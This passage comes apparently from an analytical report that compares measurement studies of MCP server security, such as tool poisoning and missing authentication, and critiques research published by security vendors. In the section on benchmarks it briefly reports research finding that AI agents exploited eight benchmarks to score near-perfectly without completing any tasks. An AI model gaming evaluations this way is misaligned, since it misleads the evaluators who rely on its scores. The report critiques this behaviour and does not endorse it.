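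To look for tool poisoning, they ran Invariant's scanner on a random sample of 83 servers and got results for 73. It flagged four of those 73 (5.5%), which by the Wilson formula is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 13%.

The paper's abstract gives the 5.5% and the total of 1,899 servers but doesn't mention the sample of 73 that the percentage comes from. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, therefore describe the result as tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers, which would be 104 servers instead of four. Trade journalists had made a similar mistake with Backslash's 7,000 servers.

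The four servers don't contradict Backslash, which found no obviously malicious server among 7,000, because Hasan and colleagues describe only "potential" tool poisoning and scanners raise many false alarms. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) manually checked a sample of alerts from existing MCP scanners and found that fewer than half were correct. The same study is the source of the earlier figure that scanners rate 96.89% of servers as risky.

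Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, also examined open-source code but found a much higher rate than Hasan and colleagues, with at least one weakness in 191 of 222 servers (86%). All 222 were in Python and had more than 100 stars. Popular projects tend to be large, which gives a scanner more code to flag. The team also used more sensitive methods, including 54 search queries that they drafted with an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They corrected the queries until all of them ran without errors, but such queries can still flag harmless code.

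More than half of Kumar and colleagues' findings concern missing or faulty checks on who is using the server and what that user may do. They treat every program that connects to a server as untrusted, so they count a missing check as a weakness. A missing check may not matter on a local server that only the developer's own AI application can reach.

Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for running MCP servers rather than scanning code. They found 7,973, of which 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. They then examined a random sample of these. Most were tests or demonstrations that did not appear to hold sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database, with more than 5,000 records open to anyone who could connect. The study covered only remote servers, so it excludes the locally run programs that Backslash scanned.

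| Study | Servers examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 open-source projects with at least 10 stars | Vulnerabilities flagged by SonarQube | 7.2% |
| Hasan and colleagues | 73 from a random sample of these | Potential tool poisoning | 5.5% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python projects with more than 100 stars | Any weakness flagged by their scanners | 86% |
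| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | No authentication | 40.55% |

Weak code and missing authentication are separate problems. A server can have clean code but no login, or a good login but a command injection flaw behind it. This table therefore doesn't show that weak code is twice as common as missing authentication, or that MCP servers became 12 times less secure between 2025 and 2026.

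Even a single set of servers can yield very different percentages, depending on what is measured. Zhou and colleagues found that 41% of servers had no authentication and 70% lacked OAuth, a standard that lets users log in and grant limited access. The second figure is higher because many servers rely on a fixed password or key instead. The team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. In another live test, Padilla found no OAuth on 91.8% of servers, which is comparable to the 70% figure rather than the 41%. Live counts also go out of date quickly. In Padilla's measurements, 41.6% of confirmed servers had disappeared by the next run about three days later.

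The closest check on NeighborJack comes from Island, another software vendor. According to SecurityBrief UK, Island found that 6.6% of the server builds it examined were set to listen on 0.0.0.0 or on an address that could be open to other machines. That rate would give about 460 of Backslash's 7,000 servers, which is consistent with the "hundreds" Backslash reported. The match is rough because Island's figure includes some builds that might listen only locally.

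Backslash's concern with command injection also has some support. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 24 publicly recorded MCP flaws, most of which involve command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. These records partly reflect what researchers choose to look for, so they do not show how common each flaw is.

### Who cites whom

Kumar and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had systematically assessed weaknesses in open-source MCP servers on a large scale. But Hasan and colleagues had done so nine months earlier. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) credits them with the first large-scale empirical study of MCP servers. Kumar and colleagues do not cite the Hasan paper, although they cite *MCPGuard* (2025), whose reference list includes it.

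Backslash's scan also came before *MCP-in-SoS* and covered far more servers. Leaving the scan out is easier to defend, because Backslash didn't publish exact counts or a method that others could repeat.

Several papers draw on Invariant's work. Hasan and colleagues used its scanner, and *MCPGuard* and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, cite its notice on tool poisoning. But Backslash does not appear among the 36 references in *MCP-in-SoS*, the 50 in the paper by Zhou and colleagues or the 13 in *Broken by Default*. The alphabetical reference lists in the papers by Morkonda and colleagues and by Hasan and colleagues have no entry under Backslash or Bismut. The June 17 version of the Hasan paper appeared eight days before Backslash published its MCP findings.

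The five reference lists suggest that Backslash's work had little influence on this research, though they are too few to show that no scholar has cited it. *MCP-38* cites pages from several security vendors, and Zhou and colleagues cite a blog post by the vendor Obsidian Security, so a general reluctance to cite companies doesn't explain Backslash's absence. A more likely reason is that Invariant gave researchers an attack to study and a scanner to run, while Backslash offered approximate counts and a new name for a flaw that MITRE had already catalogued.

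## Criticism of security research published by vendors

Both of Backslash's studies helped sell its products. The April test appeared four days before the RSA Conference opened in San Francisco, and Backslash Security (2025) invited customers to meet its team at a booth there. SecurityWeek's *RSA Conference 2025* (2025), a digest of vendors' announcements before the event, covers the study and the products in one item, which reports that LLMs write vulnerable code by default and that Backslash is releasing an MCP server, prompt rules and an extension for code editors to address the risk. In the same digest, another company, Prompt Security, announces a scanner for AI-generated code.

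Backslash Security released two free tools with the June scan. Anyone could search the MCP Server Security Hub, but companies had to register to use the second tool, which shows them the AI coding tools and MCP servers their developers use. Registration gives a vendor the names of people who are worried about the problem it sells a solution to. The company's press release added that paying customers already had this overview, along with active prompt rules. Backslash Security (2025) says it launched a fuller MCP security product in December 2025 at Black Hat Europe, another trade event. Two months later it raised $19 million as "the vibe coding security company", in a round led by the investment firm KOMPAS VC. It planned to spend part of the money on sales in the United States and Europe.

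The company's description of the April test also changed. Bismut had called it "relatively simple research", but five weeks later the page for a Backslash Security whitepaper presented it under the heading "Groundbreaking Research Findings".

None of the coverage of the two studies accuses Backslash of bias. The closest it comes to criticizing the company by name is in Virtualization Review, which notes that Backslash's advice "unsurprisingly" starts with its own Hub. Critics have raised some of the objections below against security vendors in general, and the others follow from what Backslash published.

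### Why vendors publish research

In *A tale of two cybers*, the most thorough study of the question, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay examined 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 by companies and 71 by independent research centres. They argue that the commercial reports are mainly marketing. Customers can't easily measure how well a security product works, so a vendor advertises the skill of its staff instead. A detailed account of a dramatic attack suggests that the people who investigated it could also protect the reader's company.

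Commercial reports favour attacks with unusual methods and prominent victims, especially victims who can afford the vendor's product. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) dealt with threats to civil society, such as activist groups, and only 22 made them the main subject, according to iGuRu's *Security reports*. Most reports from the independent centres focused on civil society, but commercial bias doesn't fully explain the difference, because these centres have their own priorities. Citizen Lab, for example, studies digital attacks on dissidents and human rights groups.

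People in the industry describe the motive similarly. Lenny Zeltser, chief security officer of the vendor Axonius, told Cybersecurity Dive that a good report "boosts the firm's reputation and helps bring sales leads".

The three researchers measured bias in vendors' choice of subjects, and an accurate report can still belong to a misleading collection. Their data cover accounts of attacks, not tests of LLMs or scans of code. The findings suggest that Backslash would study problems its products address, which it did both times, but they give no reason to think that it misreported its results.

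### The seller sets the test

Johnson (2026) writes in *Everyone Wins Their Own Benchmark*, "The vendor who publishes the benchmark wins the benchmark". She works for a vendor, Endor Labs, and notes that it won its own benchmark too. Her warning signs include a product that wins every category and an AI-based tool that is said to perform the same on every run, even though LLM output varies.

The first sign appears in the results for Backslash's prompt rules, which scored 100% with all seven models in JavaScript and with GPT-4.1 in Python and Java. If each score came from ten tests, that makes 90 passes out of 90.

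Rules that work very well but not always could plausibly get a perfect score. If the rules failed 1% of the time and the tests were independent, the chance of 90 passes in a row would be 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. With a 3% failure rate, it would be about 6%. The score doesn't support Bismut's claim that the rules "guarantee coverage of top risks", because a company that sends thousands of requests to an LLM would notice a 3% failure rate.

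A more important question is whether Backslash knew what the tests were when it wrote the rules. A developer who adjusts a product until it passes a test learns little about how it will do elsewhere. The usual remedy is to withhold some of the test material until the product is finished. *Cycode's AI Scanner Found 38 Bugs in MLflow* (Smith, 2026) describes how the vendor Cycode did this. Cycode built its scanner using six software projects with known flaws and held back four others for the final test. It also banned any change to the scanner that referred to a specific file or flaw in the benchmark.

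Smith learned this only by asking. A marketing director couldn't tell him how Cycode had picked the projects, but the chief technology officer explained the method in writing a day later. The officer also called the published result from a single run "an existence proof, not a rate". That description would also suit Backslash's perfect scores. Bismut doesn't mention any held-back tests.

In Backslash's defence, its test did not make its product look as good as it could have. With both Claude models, one free sentence in the prompt worked as well as the company's rules. The failures with naive prompts don't depend on the product, and Veracode and academic researchers also found high failure rates in their own tests. The objection therefore casts serious doubt on the perfect scores, but much less on the finding that LLMs often write insecure code when nobody mentions security.

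Independent tests aren't necessarily better. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (2026) calls today's security benchmarks "Halloween costumes in a security theater". It cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that AI agents could exploit eight prominent benchmarks to get near-perfect scores without completing a single task.

### Results that nobody can re-run

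Bismut quotes only one feature request and publishes neither the scoring method nor the code the models wrote, so readers cannot check whether GPT-4.1's upload feature was unsafe.

Publishing the generated code would matter even more than publishing the prompts, because AI companies update and withdraw their models. Other researchers who reran the prompts might be testing different models, but they could score the original code again at any time.

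Checking a benchmark's data can reveal errors. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of EVMBench, a public benchmark of flaws in blockchain programs, and concluded that four entries rated as high-severity flaws could not be exploited. A tool that correctly ignored them would have lost points. OpenZeppelin could find these errors only because it had the benchmark's data.

Vendors sometimes have a good reason to keep prompts private. AI companies may train their models on a public test, which would raise scores even if the models are no safer in general. This doesn't justify withholding a scoring method, or code that old models have already written. Companies with something to sell can still publish their data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released the full dataset of its Deception Benchmark, which has 14,822 code samples in 16 languages and tests whether an AI model can distinguish real flaws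 from code that only looks risky.

The June scan is easier to check than the April test because the servers' code is public. An outsider can look up a server in the Hub, open its code and see whether it listens on 0.0.0.0. But nobody can use the Hub to reconstruct the June 2025 total of "hundreds", because Backslash adds entries every day and left out its findings on verified publishers at launch.

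### Weaknesses counted as victims

A code scan can count the programs that an attacker might be able to abuse, but not the people an attacker has harmed. The OECD monitor blurred this distinction when it labelled Backslash's scan an "AI incident" and listed economic, reputational and human-rights harms in its entry.

Many apparent weaknesses can't be exploited. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes a search for flaws in more than 19,000 MCP server repositories. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that the company's AI tools flagged were exploitable. The company estimated that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories contained an exploitable flaw. Backslash gave no comparable figure for the "hundreds" and "dozens" it reported.

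In the research's defense, counting weaknesses is useful because it can be done before anyone is hurt. Naamnih and Ginzburg described what an attacker could do and did not claim that anyone had done it. Backslash can hardly be blamed for every journalist who misread the research, though exact numbers would have made misreading less likely.

In another case, the researchers themselves blurred the distinction. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) said that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of its four authors worked for MIT Sloan's cybersecurity group and two for Safe Security, a vendor.

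The figure came from a list of 2,811 attacks. The paper attributes 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Its table names eight criminal groups whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so the researchers counted every attack by any group they believed used AI. They did not establish that AI played a part in each attack. LockBit alone accounts for 815 attacks, and the share would fall to 52% if it were not counted as AI-enabled.

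The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of these groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it offered no evidence that they used AI, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports. MIT Sloan removed the paper from its website. Siegel replied that a revised version was on its way and that the paper's main point was the growing use of AI in ransomware and the need to measure it. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that Safe Security funded the collaboration and had two MIT professors on its board.

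The ransomware paper contained the error even though it had a university's name on the cover. Backslash's scan made no claim of this kind, since it reported flaws and did not present them as anything else. But the ransomware paper listed its groups and the number of attacks by each, so readers can work out where the 80% came from, which they can't do for Backslash's "hundreds".

### A new name for a known flaw

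Security vendors prefer to publish findings that look new. A researcher at one firm told Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay that a public report needs "something unique, something that hasn't been reported before". The problem of servers listening on 0.0.0.0 was neither unique nor previously unreported, but Naamnih and Ginzburg don't mention MITRE's entry or the warning in the MCP specification. The name "MCP NeighborJack" also suggests a flaw peculiar to MCP. A developer might conclude that only MCP servers have the problem, when any program that opens a network port can have it.

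The names vendors give to security flaws can also be useful. Invariant Labs was a vendor too, and Snyk (2025), a larger one, credits it with "discovering and naming" tool poisoning and rug pulls. Backslash used both terms in its own scan two months later. Tool poisoning needed a name, but NeighborJack was a new name for a flaw that already had one.

Still, few people read MITRE's catalogue unless they need to. Zeltser said that mundane subjects such as basic security hygiene probably attract less attention, which is why so many reports are about spectacular attacks by governments. Choosing the right network address is mundane too, but Backslash got several trade magazines to cover it by using a catchy name and a story about a stranger in a café. The coverage was useful if it led developers to change the setting, though it doesn't show that any did.

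### The case for vendor research

*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, concedes that companies' threat reports are marketing but warns that dismissing them "creates blind spots". Its argument is about AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see how criminals use their models when nobody else can. It applies only weakly to Backslash, because anyone could have sent prompts to the same seven models or downloaded the same servers.

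Backslash had staff who could do the research quickly. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the April test covered current versions of the models, whereas Morkonda, Selim and Assal's May 2026 paper included models from 2024. Backslash scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers only seven months after Anthropic released MCP. Hasan and colleagues' academic study had collected 1,899 that spring.

Companies can also afford large tests. IOActive's *The Security Gap in AI Generated Code* (2026) covers 27 AI systems and 730 prompts in 27 programming languages. If every system answered every prompt, the test produced 19,710 pieces of code. IOActive scored them with 72 automated detectors, which is practical at this scale but doesn't show how many flaws the detectors missed or wrongly reported. The prompts cover 219 types of vulnerability, or about three prompts per type, so even a test this large provides little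 evidence about any single type.

Repeating a measurement can correct a hasty study. Veracode, which sells security testing, has given the same 80 tasks to successive generations of models. Its *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) found that most new models still passed only about 50% to 59% of the tests, but it also reported meaningful improvement in OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, even though Veracode profits from worry about AI-written code.

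Bismut, of Backslash, expected many of the differences between models to "diminish over time". The seven models Backslash tested ranged from 10% to 60% with naive prompts, while the models that Veracode added in 2026 ranged from 50% to 68%. The narrower range fits his prediction but is weak evidence for it, because the tasks differ and a test with only ten tasks exaggerates the gaps between models.

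Invariant's work could be checked more directly, because Hasan and colleagues ran its scanner on servers they chose themselves. The company grew out of the university ETH Zurich in 2024, and Snyk bought it for an undisclosed price on June 24, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). Backslash published its scan the next day.

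| Study | Who was behind it | What they sell | Is the sample stated? | Can others re-run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backslash, code test | The company | A platform for securing AI-assisted programming | Models and flaws, but not the number of prompts or runs | No |
| Backslash, MCP scan | The company | The same platform | More than 7,000 servers, with findings only as "hundreds" or "dozens" | Only server by server |
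| Veracode, code tests | The company | Security testing | 80 tasks in four languages, more than 100 models | Veracode repeats it on new models |
| Invariant Labs, tool poisoning | The company, now part of Snyk | Safeguards for AI agents and scans of MCP servers | No sample, because it described an attack | Others have used its scanner |
| Morkonda and colleagues | Academic researchers | No product | 81 prompts, seven tools | In part, because GPT-4o did some of the scoring and its answers can vary |
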